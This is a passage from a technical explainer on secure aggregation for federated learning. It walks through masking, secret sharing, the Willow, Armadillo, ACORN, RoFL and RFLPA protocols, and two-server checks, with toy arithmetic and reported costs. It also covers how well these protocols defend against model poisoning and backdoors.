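The server learns only the sum from the three uploads. If the updates had been 0, 0 and 6, and the masks 37, 83 and 56, the clients would have uploaded the same 20, 19 and 67. Every set of updates that adds up to 6 would produce these uploads with some set of masks, and all sets of masks are equally likely.

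Real updates are long vectors of decimals, so each client clips, scales and rounds its entries to whole numbers before masking each one separately. Phones usually cannot connect to each other, so the server relays their messages. To keep the masks from the server, the clients use Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each client publishes one key and keeps another private. When two clients each combine their own private key with the other's public key, they get the same secret number, which the server cannot compute from the public keys alone. Both clients then use a pseudorandom generator to expand this number into a mask as long as the update, so that clients do not have to send each other full-length masks.

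### Secret shares for clients that drop out

Suppose client 3 loses its connection before uploading. The server holds 20 + 19 = 39, but the updates of clients 1 and 2 add up to 3. The extra 36 comes from the two masks that client 3's upload would have cancelled (82 + 54 = 136, which is 36 modulo 100). The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for those masks, but one of them might drop out before answering, which would leave more masks to recover, and so on.

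Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each client prepare for the possibility that it drops out. Before uploading, the client splits its private key into shares and distributes them among the other clients, encrypted so that the server cannot read them in transit. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it.

With $t = 2$, Shamir's secret sharing uses a straight line. If client 3's key is 20, client 3 picks a random slope, say 7, and gives client 1 the value 20 + 7 = 27 and client 2 the value 20 + 14 = 34. From both values the server can work out the slope and subtract it from 27 to get 20. One value alone is consistent with every possible key, because each key has a line that produces that value. Larger thresholds use a curve instead of a line, and the real arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Once the server has the key, it recomputes client 3's masks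 and removes them.

### A second mask for clients that are only late

This recovery can expose client 3's update if client 3 was only slow and its upload of 67 arrives after the server has rebuilt the client's masks. The server can then compute 67 + 82 + 54 = 203, which becomes 3, the value of client 3's update. A dishonest server could do this on purpose by falsely claiming that client 3 had dropped out.

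Each client therefore adds another random mask of its own, and distributes shares of that as well.

| Client | Update | Pair masks | Own mask | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +37, +82 | 11 | 31 |
| 2 | 2 | −37, +54 | 45 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | −82, −54 | 70 | 37 |

For each client, the server may now request shares of either the private key or the own mask. Honest clients never release both for the same client. If all three uploads arrive, the server requests shares of the own masks and computes 31 + 64 + 37 − (11 + 45 + 70) = 6. If client 3 drops out, the server requests shares of client 3's key and of the other two clients' own masks. It uses the key to work out the pair masks left in the sum, which total 36, and computes 31 + 64 − 11 − 45 − 36 = 3. If client 3's upload of 37 arrives late, removing the pair masks gives 73, which is client 3's value of 3 plus its own mask of 70, which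 the server cannot remove.

A dishonest server might tell some clients that client 3 had left and others that it had stayed, to collect both kinds of share. With a threshold of two, it would need answers from four clients, but there are only three. In general, a threshold above half the clients defeats a server acting alone, and one above two thirds also protects against a server colluding with up to a third of them. Clients must also sign the list of survivors and check that enough others have signed the same list before they release any shares.

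### What clients pay

A client takes part in four message rounds. It publishes its keys, distributes its shares, uploads its masked update and releases the shares the server needs for unmasking. The signed list adds a fifth round.

Nearly all of the computation goes into expanding masks, since each client needs one for every other client. Using a workstation rather than a phone, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 0.85 seconds per client with 500 clients and updates of 100,000 entries, and 1.7 seconds with 1,000 clients. The time grows in proportion to update length, so with 10 million entries and 1,000 clients, masking alone would take more than two minutes on the same machine.

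When clients drop out, the surviving clients have almost no extra work, but the server has much more, because it has to regenerate one mask for every pair of a missing and a surviving client. With 1,000 clients, the server's computing time rose from 5 seconds with no dropouts to 181 seconds when 10% of the clients dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did.

Secure aggregation typically less than doubles traffic. With 1,024 clients and about a million entries of 16 bits, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without it. Most of the increase comes from the extra bits each entry needs to hold the total, because 1,024 numbers of 16 bits can add up to a number of 26 bits. Keys and shares account for the rest. At the average mobile upload speed, 10 million entries would take about 18 seconds to upload instead of 11.

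Staying online long enough is harder for a phone. In a test between data centres, a run with 1,000 clients kept each of them busy for 23.5 seconds on average, even though fewer than 1% dropped out. Phones also have to wait for a group to form. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) point out in *Willow* that if ten phones check in per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first may leave before the last arrive. Many phones are available for less than ten minutes at a time.

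*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier and shorter account, aimed to tolerate the loss of up to a third of the clients. If too few clients remain to reach the threshold, the server gets no sum and that round's work is lost.

Clients can exchange masks with only some of the others. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced the growth in each client's computation and traffic from linear to polylogarithmic in the number of clients, so when a group becomes a thousand times larger, each client's computation and traffic increase several times instead of a thousand times. The clients still have to wait for one another.

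### Why the server can no longer compute a median

The updates (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 6) both add up to 6, but their medians are 2 and 0, so a server that receives only the sum cannot compute the median. More computing power would not help, because the uploads of 20, 19 and 67 fit both sets of updates equally well.

Krum fails for the same reason. In the earlier five-client example, the updates add up to 54 and Krum returns 1.0. If five clients each sent 10.8, the sum would also be 54, but Krum would return 10.8. FLTrust fails as well. *LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that rules that filter clients by distance need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

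The server can still inspect the sum. If the mean jumps to 10.8, it can discard the round and try again with other clients, as Bonawitz and colleagues proposed for obviously malformed results. But it cannot tell which client to exclude. Bonawitz and colleagues also acknowledge that a client that only doubles its values may go unnoticed, and a careful backdoor would be even harder to detect. The server also has no individual updates to keep for later unlearning.

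The server also cannot enforce a norm bound, because it cannot measure the length of an update it never sees. A client could prove in zero knowledge that its update is short enough, but in 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one such proof would take more resources than the entire protocol. Armadillo, the subject of the next section, uses proofs that take far fewer resources.

### A geometric median from several sums

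The argument about the median applies to a server that gets one sum. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) let the server request several sums in a row, and the clients reweight their updates each time.

They compute the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. The mean minimises the total *squared* distance, so a faraway update pulls it strongly. A faraway update pulls the geometric median no harder than a near one.

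The server starts with a guess $z$ and sends it to the clients. Client $k$, with the update $w_k$ and the usual weight $\alpha_k$ for its number of examples, calculates a new weight that shrinks with its distance from the guess:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k \rVert)}, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_k \beta_k w_k}{\sum_k \beta_k}$$

The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. Both sums on the right come from secure aggregation, so the server learns neither the updates nor the weights of individual clients. The server then sends the new guess to the clients, which repeat the calculation.

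In the five-client example, an ordinary secure average gives a first guess of 10.8. The honest clients are between 9.7 and 9.9 away from it and the attacker is 39.2 away, so the attacker gets about a quarter of an honest client's weight in the second average. That average gives 3.9, the third 1.8 and the fourth 1.2, approaching the true median of 1.0. Pillutla and colleagues found in their experiments that three to five averages gave a good approximation, and they settled on three.

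This triples the communication. With the masking protocol, one round of training needs three secure averages, which take twelve message rounds in total, and the clients have to keep the same updates throughout. Phones that leave between averages change the set of updates and therefore the median.

The geometric median tolerates malicious clients as long as they hold less than half of the weight, although the guarantee weakens as they approach half. If malicious clients hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, the exact geometric median is at most $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times as far from the ideal model as the worst honest update. That factor is about 2.7 when they hold 20% of the weight and 11 when they hold 45%.

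The method also relies on every client to calculate its own weight honestly. If the attacker in the example claims a weight of 100 in the second average instead of 0.026, the guess jumps to 49.8. Pillutla and colleagues assume that clients do not do this, and they state that no method built from secure averages can withstand clients that cheat during aggregation. They suggest enclaves as a possible fix. Without enclaves, the method suits clients with faulty sensors or corrupted training data, whose software still follows the protocol.

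The experiments offer only limited support even there. When Pillutla and colleagues corrupted the training data, the geometric median helped a simple linear model, but two neural networks did about as well with plain averaging. The geometric median had a clear advantage when malicious clients wrote their updates directly to reverse the average. It still converged, while plain averaging broke down in almost every test. But an attacker that can rewrite its updates can usually also lie about its weight.

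### What the sum still reveals

A sum over many clients protects their data in much the same way as a large batch does. It protects less when the group is small or when the server already knows part of the total. If clients 1 and 2 tell the server their updates, which add up to 3, the server can subtract 3 from the total of 6 to get client 3's update. The standard definition of security, which Mansouri and colleagues call aggregator obliviousness, allows this because it protects only information that the sum of the honest clients' updates doesn't reveal.

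Repeated rounds can also expose a single client's update. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 take part on Monday and the server receives a sum of 6, then only clients 1 and 2 take part on Tuesday and it receives 3. If clients 1 and 2 sent the same updates on both days, client 3's update was 3. Real updates change between rounds, so the server gets only an estimate, but a client whose data stays the same often sends similar updates. Over hundreds of rounds with different groups, the server collects many equations about the same clients. An operator can limit this by putting clients into fixed groups that always take part together, so that subtracting one sum from another never isolates a single client. Such groups are hard to maintain when the clients are phones with irregular availability.

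Differential privacy, the more general countermeasure, adds enough random noise to the sum that the result hardly depends on any one client. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially when few clients contribute to the sum.

A dishonest server can also tamper with the model it sends out. It could send client 3 the real model and everyone else a model built so that training produces no change. The others would upload masked zeros, so the sum would be client 3's update. To prevent this, clients can derive their pair masks from a fingerprint of the model they received as well as from their shared secret. Two clients with different models then produce masks that don't cancel, so the server gets random numbers. This does not help if the server sends everyone the same tampered model.

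The server could also fake the other clients, in this case clients 1 and 2, and would then know their updates and shares. Bonawitz and colleagues rule this out either with a registry of client identities that the server cannot forge or by assuming that the server behaves honestly while the clients exchange keys.

### One message per client: Willow

Willow, which Bell-Clark and colleagues presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, removes the need for clients to wait. A client sends one message whenever it is ready, without contacting other clients, and can then go offline. A small committee, which can consist of other phones, helps the server at the end.

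The protocol uses encryption that lets the server add updates while they are still encrypted. In a toy version, everyone knows the number 17, and arithmetic again wraps around at 100. Each client picks a secret key and adds 17 times the key to its update. With the keys 4, 9 and 5, the updates 1, 2 and 3 become 69, 55 and 88. The server adds these and gets 12. To decrypt this total, it needs only the sum of the keys, which is 18, and not any individual key. It subtracts 17 × 18 = 306, which wraps around to 6, and gets 6, the sum of the updates.

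In the real scheme, a long public list of random numbers takes the place of the 17, so that a short key can mask a long update. The client also adds small random errors, without which the server could solve for the key. The rest of the protocol has to deliver the sum of the keys safely:

1. The committee members jointly create a public key. Each holds only a part of the matching private key.
2. A client masks its update, encrypts its own short key with the committee's public key, and sends both to the server.
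3. The server adds up the masked updates and, separately, the encrypted keys.
4. The committee decrypts the sum of the keys, and the server uses it to unmask the sum of the updates.

The committee handles only keys, so its work doesn't depend on the length of the updates. Bell-Clark and colleagues assumed a committee of 100 members in their tests. A majority of members must be honest, and they have more to do than ordinary clients. To protect against a server that follows the protocol, they take part in one message round of setup and two of decryption. To protect against a dishonest server, they take part in two rounds of setup and three of decryption.

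Each client must also prove that it knows the key it encrypted. Otherwise an attacker could copy client 1's encrypted key of 4, turn it into an encryption of −4 without learning the number, and submit that as its own. If client 3 were the only other participant, the sum of the keys would be client 3's key, 5. The proof covers only the key, so it doesn't show that the update is harmless.

A client encrypts an update of 100,000 entries in 8.5 milliseconds and uploads 494 kB. For 10 million entries, encryption takes 260 milliseconds and the upload is 38 MB, which takes about 21 seconds at average mobile speed. The proof takes up to 1.8 seconds, but the client can prepare it before it has an update to send. The server checks each client's proof in about 0.4 seconds. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that adding up a million updates of 10 million entries each would cost under 50 US cents in rented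 computing time.

Because each client sends only one message, the server also cannot use the geometric median, which would require clients to come back with new weights for every average. Willow therefore makes it much easier for weak clients to participate but leaves the server with even fewer ways to resist poisoning.

A dishonest server could ask the committee to decrypt the key of just one client, or count the same client several times. Committee members or other helpers therefore check that the encrypted sum contains each client at most once. The server can still invent clients, because Willow has no registry of contributors. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose differential privacy to limit the damage. *TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) objects that one-message protocols such as Willow give differential privacy at best. Its own protocol promises full privacy with one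 message per client, but requires a registry of keys.

### A lighter committee: WillowFold

Checking every client's contribution is a burden with millions of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the server prove that it added everything up correctly. Each step of the addition carries a short proof that covers that step and all the earlier ones, so the committee has to check only the last one. With 8 million clients, that proof is under 60 kB and takes less than a second to check, about 100,000 times better than Willow.

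The server also needs to store only a 4-byte identifier per client instead of 1.5 kB, which reduces storage for 8 million clients from 12 GB to 32 MB. These savings benefit the committee and the server, but ordinary clients still send a message like Willow's. Hafezi and colleagues also closed a gap in Willow's security proof by showing that the clients' proofs need a stronger property to rule out the attack with copied keys.

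*DisAgg* criticises one-message methods for the heavy cryptography they impose on clients and server. It instead has a small committee of clients do the adding, which reduces the work for most clients but increases it for those on the committee.

### Google's deployment of May 2026

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), by two of Willow's designers, describes a Google system that combines one-message aggregation with an enclave. Google had already deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but their use was limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages.

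In the new system, phones encrypt their data so that the server can add up both the data and the keys. Small committees of phones help decrypt the total, which also contains noise for differential privacy. The server's part of the protocol has public code and runs inside an enclave.

The two protections compensate for each other's weaknesses. Researchers regularly find ways to extract data from enclaves, for instance by observing memory access or timing, but an attacker who broke into this one would find only encrypted contributions. The enclave in turn makes it harder for the operator to alter the aggregation code unnoticed. This enclave only adds up contributions, unlike the enclaves in a later section, which run the poisoning defence itself.

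The deployment is used for analytics in Android SafetyCore, not for model training. SafetyCore is a system service that helps protect phone users from unwanted content, and Google wants to know how accurate its classifiers are without seeing what they flagged. According to Bell-Clark and colleagues, analytics may add up values from billions of contributions over a week, whereas a round of federated learning typically combines long updates from thousands of clients.

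## Clients that prove their updates are valid: Armadillo

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server, but a client can still use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the server that its update meets a condition, without revealing anything else about the update. Most systems check a norm bound, which is a limit on the update's size.

Suppose the limit in the five-client example is 2. An attacker that wanted to send 50 can now send at most 2, which makes the mean (1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 instead of 10.8. It could lower the mean to 0.4 by sending −2. Honest clients also clip updates that exceed the limit, so the dialect speaker whose data yields 3.0 would send 2 and move the mean to 1.2 as well, whereas the median and Krum gave that user no influence.

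Systems measure the size of an update in two ways. The $L_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign. For the update (3, −4), these norms are 5 and 4.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time such proofs take to seconds for small models. The system is designed for one powerful server and many weak clients.

### Three message rounds

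Armadillo hides updates much as Willow does. In the toy version, clients with the keys 4, 9 and 5 turn the updates 1, 2 and 3 into 69, 55 and 88, and the server needs only the sum of the keys, 18, to decrypt the total. Armadillo's clients split their keys into shares for the decryptors, a committee of other clients chosen at random in advance.

1. Each client sends the server its encrypted update, one encrypted key share for every decryptor, and its proofs. An ordinary client can then go offline.
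2. The server checks the proofs, discards the clients whose proofs fail, and forwards the other clients' shares to the decryptors. Each decryptor checks its shares and reports any that are wrong.
3. The server tells the decryptors which clients remain. Each decryptor adds up its shares from those clients and returns the total. From these totals the server computes the sum of the keys and decrypts the sum of the updates.

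With three decryptors, each client can use a straight line for its shares, as in the earlier example of Shamir's secret sharing:

| | Key | Decryptor 1 | Decryptor 2 | Decryptor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Client 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Client 3 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Total | 18 | 28 | 38 | 48 |

The totals rise by 10 from one decryptor to the next, so the server subtracts 10 from 28 and gets 18. It never receives the shares of any individual key. Any two totals are enough, so one decryptor can drop out.

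A real key has 256 numbers. The client hides them all in one curve, so each decryptor still receives only one number per client. This packing requires a large committee, and Ma and colleagues use 512 decryptors. If fewer than 76 of them collude with the server, they learn nothing about an honest client's key from their shares.

### What the proof establishes

The client first commits to its key, its update and its shares. A commitment hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that it encrypted the committed update with the committed key, that the update is within both norm bounds, and that the shares belong to the key.

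The client also has to prove that the random error in its encryption is small. Otherwise it could prove that its update is 2 and hide another 48 in the error.

The proof of the $L_2$ bound uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the bound is 10 and the update is (6, 5). The squared length is 36 + 25 = 61, which is 39 less than the squared bound of 100. The client finds that 39 = 25 + 9 + 4 + 1 and proves, without revealing any of the numbers, that 6² + 5² + 5² + 3² + 2² + 1² = 100. A client with the update (9, 8) has a squared length of 145 and would need four squares that add up to −45, which is impossible.

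It becomes possible if the arithmetic wraps around. If it wraps around at 1,000, the second client could use 27, 15, 1 and 0, because 81 + 64 + 729 + 225 + 1 = 1,100, which becomes 100. Real proofs use arithmetic that wraps around at a 253-bit number, so the client also proves that all its numbers are too small for this to happen. The $L_\infty$ bound takes more work to prove because it needs a similar set of squares for every entry.

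### Dropping a cheating client

If a client's proof fails, the server leaves that client's encrypted update out of the sum and never forwards its shares. The other clients do not have to repeat anything.

A client could also pass the server's checks and still send a decryptor a wrong share, because the server cannot read the shares. Suppose client 3 does this to decryptor 2. If decryptor 2 left client 3 out, its total would be 21, while decryptor 1 would still report 28. The line through those two totals gives 35 as the sum of the keys, which is wrong whether or not client 3 is included. The decryptors therefore have to drop the same clients.

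Decryptor 2 complains to the server, and the server tells all three decryptors to leave out client 3. Their totals become 17, 21 and 25, which give 13, the sum of the first two keys. The server then decrypts 69 + 55 and gets 3, the sum of the first two updates.

A malicious decryptor cannot use a false complaint to exclude an honest client, because any decryptor that complains has to reveal the disputed share and prove that it decrypted the share correctly. The server can check this in about 0.14 milliseconds. Complaints could leak data if an attacker copied an honest client's encrypted shares, submitted them as its own and waited for decryptors to reveal them. To prevent this, each encrypted share carries a label that ties it to its sender and to the current aggregation.

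A decryptor can also send a false total. With four decryptors, the honest totals in the example would be 28, 38, 48 and 58. If one decryptor sends a false total, the other three totals still lie on a line, so the server can identify the false one. The full protocol uses the same principle. With 512 decryptors, Armadillo tolerates overall corruption and dropout rates of up to 5%, except with negligible probability.

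### What a client pays

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Ma and colleagues measured the client's work on one thread of an Apple M4 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Step | About 1,000 parameters | About 16,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that no entry of the update is too large | 0.38 s | 5.83 s |
| Prove that the update is short enough | 0.14 s | 2.06 s |
| Prove that the encryption error is small | 0.39 s | 6.23 s |
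| Other proofs | 0.10 s | 0.73 s |
| Encryption, shares and commitments | under 0.1 s | about 0.2 s |
| Total | about 1.1 s | about 15 s |

A client sends 166 KB for the smaller model and 660 KB for the larger one. Each encrypted entry takes 32 bytes instead of the usual four, so the larger upload is about ten times its unencrypted size. Sending it still takes less than half a second at average mobile speed. A decryptor's work depends on the number of clients, not the size of the model. With 1,000 clients, a decryptor downloads 224 KB and computes for 0.08 seconds.

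Having few rounds saves more time than any of these steps takes. In each round, the server waits for a fixed time and treats late clients as dropouts. If a protocol can lose 10% of its clients over all its rounds, three rounds allow about 3.3% to be late in each, while nine allow only about 1.1%. A protocol with more rounds therefore also has to wait longer in each one.

In a simulation with 1,000 clients, Armadillo waited 12 seconds per round. ACORN-robust, an earlier system with the same guarantee against cheating clients, needed 9 to 13 rounds of 22.5 to 25.5 seconds each. Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds, while ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. The ACORN-robust figures leave out its server's computation. Ma and colleagues estimated its clients' computation by counting operations because its designers never implemented it.

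### Small models and a fast test machine

Ma and colleagues intend Armadillo for small models on mobile and edge devices and explicitly exclude large language models. The largest model they test has about 16,000 parameters, whereas Google's deployed federated systems train models with millions. The proof time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would take about 15 minutes on the M4, which is longer than many phones stay available. A model with ten million would take more than two and a half hours.

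The M4 is also a fast chip. In slides on the system, Ma and colleagues reported 1 to 10 seconds on a MacBook Air with an M2, which is not a weak device either. On a phone ten times slower than the M4, the proofs for 16,000 parameters would take 150 seconds, longer than Armadillo's total waiting time. Armadillo's lead over ACORN-robust would shrink to about a factor of two, because its clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as ACORN-robust's.

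Microcontrollers would struggle even with small models. In the earlier example, an ESP32-S3 trained a 20,595-parameter model, which is only slightly larger than Armadillo's biggest test. Training already used about 750 kB of working memory, and the encrypted update alone would take up another 659 kB. A chip 100 times slower than the M4 would need 25 minutes for the proofs in the 16,000-parameter test.

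The test settings also limit precision by restricting each entry of an update to a whole number from −6 to 6, so that the sum of up to 5,000 updates fits into 16 bits. Ma and colleagues measured the protocol's overhead but did not report how accurately a model trains with only 13 possible values per entry.

### EIFFeL, RoFL and ACORN

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and a proof that it is valid into shares for all the other clients. Those clients then verify the proof together under the server's supervision. EIFFeL can enforce any public rule that applies to one update at a time, not just a norm bound. Training a digit classifier with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, took 2.4 seconds per round.

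EIFFeL's drawback is that every client handles data from every other client, and the work grows with the square of the number of clients. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) puts EIFFeL's traffic at 94 MB per client for 100 clients and only 10,000 parameters.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) instead added norm proofs to secure aggregation with masks. Each client commits to every entry of its update separately, which makes the upload large. To save computation, the server can check the $L_\infty$ bound on a random sample of the entries. If it checks 5% of them, it misses all of 100 oversized entries less than 1% of the time, but it misses a single oversized entry 95% of the time.

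Bell and colleagues reduced the commitment for an update of any length to 256 bits. A client on a standard laptop can prove an $L_\infty$ bound for 250,000 entries in under 80 seconds. They offer two versions, ACORN-detect and ACORN-robust, which differ in what happens after someone cheats.

The table compares the systems for 1,000 clients and about 262,000 parameters. The traffic figures for the first four systems come from Bell and colleagues. The figure for Armadillo assumes that it would still need 32 bytes per entry at that size.

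| System | Message rounds | Traffic per client | When a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Drops the client |
| RoFL | 6 | over 51 MB | Drops a client whose norm proof fails, but abandons the round if the masks do not cancel |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | 1.03 MB | Abandons the round |
| ACORN-robust | 9 to 13 | 1.35 MB | Drops the client |
| Armadillo | 3 | about 8.5 MB | Drops the client |

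Abandoning the round protects the model from a bad update, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that an attacker can then stop the training by sending just one malformed update per round.

ACORN-robust avoids this by making each pair of clients that share a mask commit to the same value. If the commitments differ, the server can exclude the cheater. Two malicious clients that share a mask can hide each other's cheating, so the protocol needs extra rounds to remove them step by step. All clients must stay available for those rounds, whereas Armadillo contacts ordinary clients once. For phones with irregular availability, this is a good reason to accept Armadillo's larger uploads and longer computation.

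### The server has to follow the protocol

Armadillo's privacy proof covers a server that follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn from what it receives and colludes with a limited number of malicious clients. A server that breaks the protocol could exploit the complaints by forwarding an honest client's encrypted share with a false commitment. The decryptor would see a mismatch and reveal the share. If the server did this with enough decryptors, it could recover the client's key and decrypt its update.

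ACORN-robust has the same restriction. Bell and colleagues claim that ACORN-detect protects clients' data even from a dishonest server, and Lycklama and colleagues claim the same for RoFL. Ma and colleagues object that neither paper contains a formal proof that covers the norm checks, and that the usual proof technique does not work once clients must prove how they computed their masks.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server instead proves to outsiders that it filtered and combined the updates correctly, but it receives every update in the clear.

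### Which attacks a norm bound stops

A proof can only enforce the bound that the server sets. If the bound in the five-client example were 10 instead of 2, the attacker could still raise the mean to 2.8. If it were 0.1, every client would have to clip its update and training would slow down. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a fixed bound lets attackers send updates that are larger relative to honest ones later in training.

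Lycklama and colleagues therefore ask clients to report the size of their updates and set the bound at 1.5 times the median. In the example the median is 1.0, so the bound is 1.5 and the attacker can raise the mean only to 1.1. The reports need no proof, because the median withstands false reports from fewer than half the clients. But they reveal the size of each update to the server.

The researchers tested norm bounds, which limit the length of a client's update, against backdoors in two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Without a bound, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update 30-fold for the digits or 100-fold for CIFAR-10. Bounds of 4 and 5 stopped three attacks adapted to such limits.

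A client that attacked in every round also failed if it targeted common inputs, for example by trying to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones. Its success rate stayed below 10% throughout training. On the digits, the attack still failed when the attacker controlled 6.6% of the clients in each round, but it succeeded more than half the time when the attacker controlled 26.7%.

Persistent attacks on rare inputs succeeded with only one malicious client per round. The attacker taught the model to read European-style sevens as ones, or to classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. Honest clients seldom have such images, so their updates do little to correct the error. The attacker doesn't need large updates, and training on wrongly labelled images worked too.

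Artificial triggers have the same effect. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to common images, the success rate of the attack on the digits rose by more than 85 percentage points, because no honest client had images with that pattern. A norm bound therefore offers little protection against the best-known kind of backdoor if the attacker can take part often enough. The researchers see no simple remedy, because a model that could not learn from rare examples would also work poorly for honest users with unusual data.

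They consider persistent attacks unlikely in practice because a server picks phones at random from a large population. To take part regularly, an attacker would need more than 1% of all devices, which they put at hundreds of thousands of phones in a large deployment. This argument is reasonable for phones, but not for a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) adds that RoFL does not prevent an attacker from registering fake clients, which would be much easier than hacking real phones. Armadillo relies on a registry of client keys, so its protection also depends on how hard it is to register fake clients.

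The case for norm bounds is stronger against untargeted poisoning. Bell and colleagues cite a study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, who concluded that a norm bound is enough to protect production systems from these attacks and questioned the need for rules that need more resources.

### Checking direction as well as size: RFLPA

An attacker can stay within a norm bound and still push the model in the wrong direction. FLTrust guards against this, but its server has to read the updates. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) applies FLTrust's rule to hidden updates in four message rounds.

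1. Each client rescales its update to the length of the server's reference update, splits it into shares and distributes them among the other clients through the server.
2. The clients use their shares to compute shares of each update's length and of its dot product with the reference. They split these results again and exchange them.
3. They combine what they received and send it to the server, which recovers one length and one dot product per client. It checks the length and turns the dot product into a trust score.
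4. The server sends out the trust scores. Each client adds up its shares of the updates with these weights, and the server reconstructs the weighted sum.

In the earlier FLTrust example, the reference was (5, 0) and an honest client sent (4, 3). Their dot product is 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20. Dividing this by the reference's squared length, 25, gives the trust score of 0.8. The malicious update that the server rescaled to (1.4, 4.8) has a dot product of 7 with the reference, so its score is 0.28.

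To save traffic, clients pack several entries of an update into one share. Without the second exchange of shares in rounds 2 and 3, this packing would leak a separate dot product for each group of entries to the server. For example, the server might receive 0, 15 and −9 for three groups, when it needs only their total, 6.

The length and dot product reveal very little about an update in a model with 1.6 million parameters, but they reveal almost all of it in a model with two, where only (4, 3) and (4, −3) fit the honest client's values. A dishonest server could learn more by choosing its reference carefully. For example, with a reference of (5, 0), it learns that the first entry of the rescaled update is exactly 4, and it could target a different entry in each round.

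Mai and colleagues tested RFLPA with a root dataset of 200 clean examples. When 30% of the clients sent large random updates on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 76% to 13%, while RFLPA's fell from 74% to 69%. RFLPA also resisted two backdoor attacks, but the researchers did not test it against the slow attacks on rare inputs that defeated RoFL's norm bound.

In RFLPA, each client transfers about 82.5 MB per round of training for a model with 1.6 million parameters, which is 13 times the size of the update itself. The amount transferred hardly changes with the number of clients, but each client's computation time rises from 3.4 minutes with 100 clients to 42.6 minutes with 400. Mai and colleagues ran these tests on a 16-core server with 64 GB of memory. Clients also have to stay online through all four message rounds, although the system tolerates losing up to 20% of them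 in each. RFLPA can therefore handle much larger models than those in Armadillo's tests, but only with small groups of clients that are fast and reliably online.

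## Checks run by a second server or in an enclave

Zero-knowledge proofs let a server check updates that it cannot read, but the clients have to compute them. Two servers can do the checking instead if each client splits its update between them. A single server can also check plain updates inside an enclave, which is meant to hide them even from the server's operator. In either case, a client can go offline soon after uploading, but it has to trust that the two operators will not combine their parts of its update, or that the hardware will keep the update hidden.

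### Splitting an update into two shares

Suppose again that arithmetic wraps around at 100 and that client 3 wants to submit the update 3. It picks a random number, 58, and sends it to server A. It sends 45 to server B, because 58 + 45 = 103, which becomes 3. Each server's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so neither server learns anything about the update.

| | Update | Share for server A | Share for server B |
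|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1 | 71 | 30 |
| Client 2 | 2 | 16 | 86 |
| Client 3 | 3 | 58 | 45 |
| Total | 6 | 45 | 61 |

Each server adds up its own column, and the two totals give 45 + 61 = 106, which becomes 6. If a phone drops out before both its shares arrive, the servers leave it out, and no other client has to do anything. A client can generate one share from a short random seed and send server A only the seed, so splitting hardly increases the upload.

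A norm check also needs squares. The servers cannot each square their own share, because 58² + 45² = 5,389, which becomes 89 instead of 9. They need a helper, which is a random number and its square, both in shares. If the random number is 12, its square is 144, which becomes 44. The servers subtract the shares of 12 from the shares of the update and exchange the results, which reveals 3 − 12 = −9. This doesn't reveal the update, because nobody knows the 12. The servers then use

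$$3^2 = 12^2 + 2 \cdot 12 \cdot (-9) + (-9)^2$$

which gives 44 − 216 + 81 = −91, or 9 after wrapping around. As −9 is now public, each server can compute its share of the answer without further messages. The servers repeat this for every entry and add up the squares to get shares of the squared length. Comparing that length with a limit, without revealing it, takes more work because the servers have to go through the number bit by bit.

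The distances Krum uses are also sums of squares. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* describes an early two-server framework that reveals only how similar clients' updates are to one another.

### SLVR: testing updates on other clients' data

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) argue in *SLVR* that zero-knowledge systems support only a limited range of checks and often depend on public validation data. Their system runs two checks on shares. One of them, the norm check, compares each update's length with the median length. In the five-client example the median is 1.0, so the update with length 50 stands out.

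The accuracy check uses private examples from other clients to test the model that an update would produce. Clients must therefore send labelled validation examples as well as updates, both in shares. This avoids FLTrust's difficulty of finding clean data that resembles the clients' data, but the examples now leave the phone, protected only by the separation between the computing parties. Malicious clients can also send mislabelled examples.

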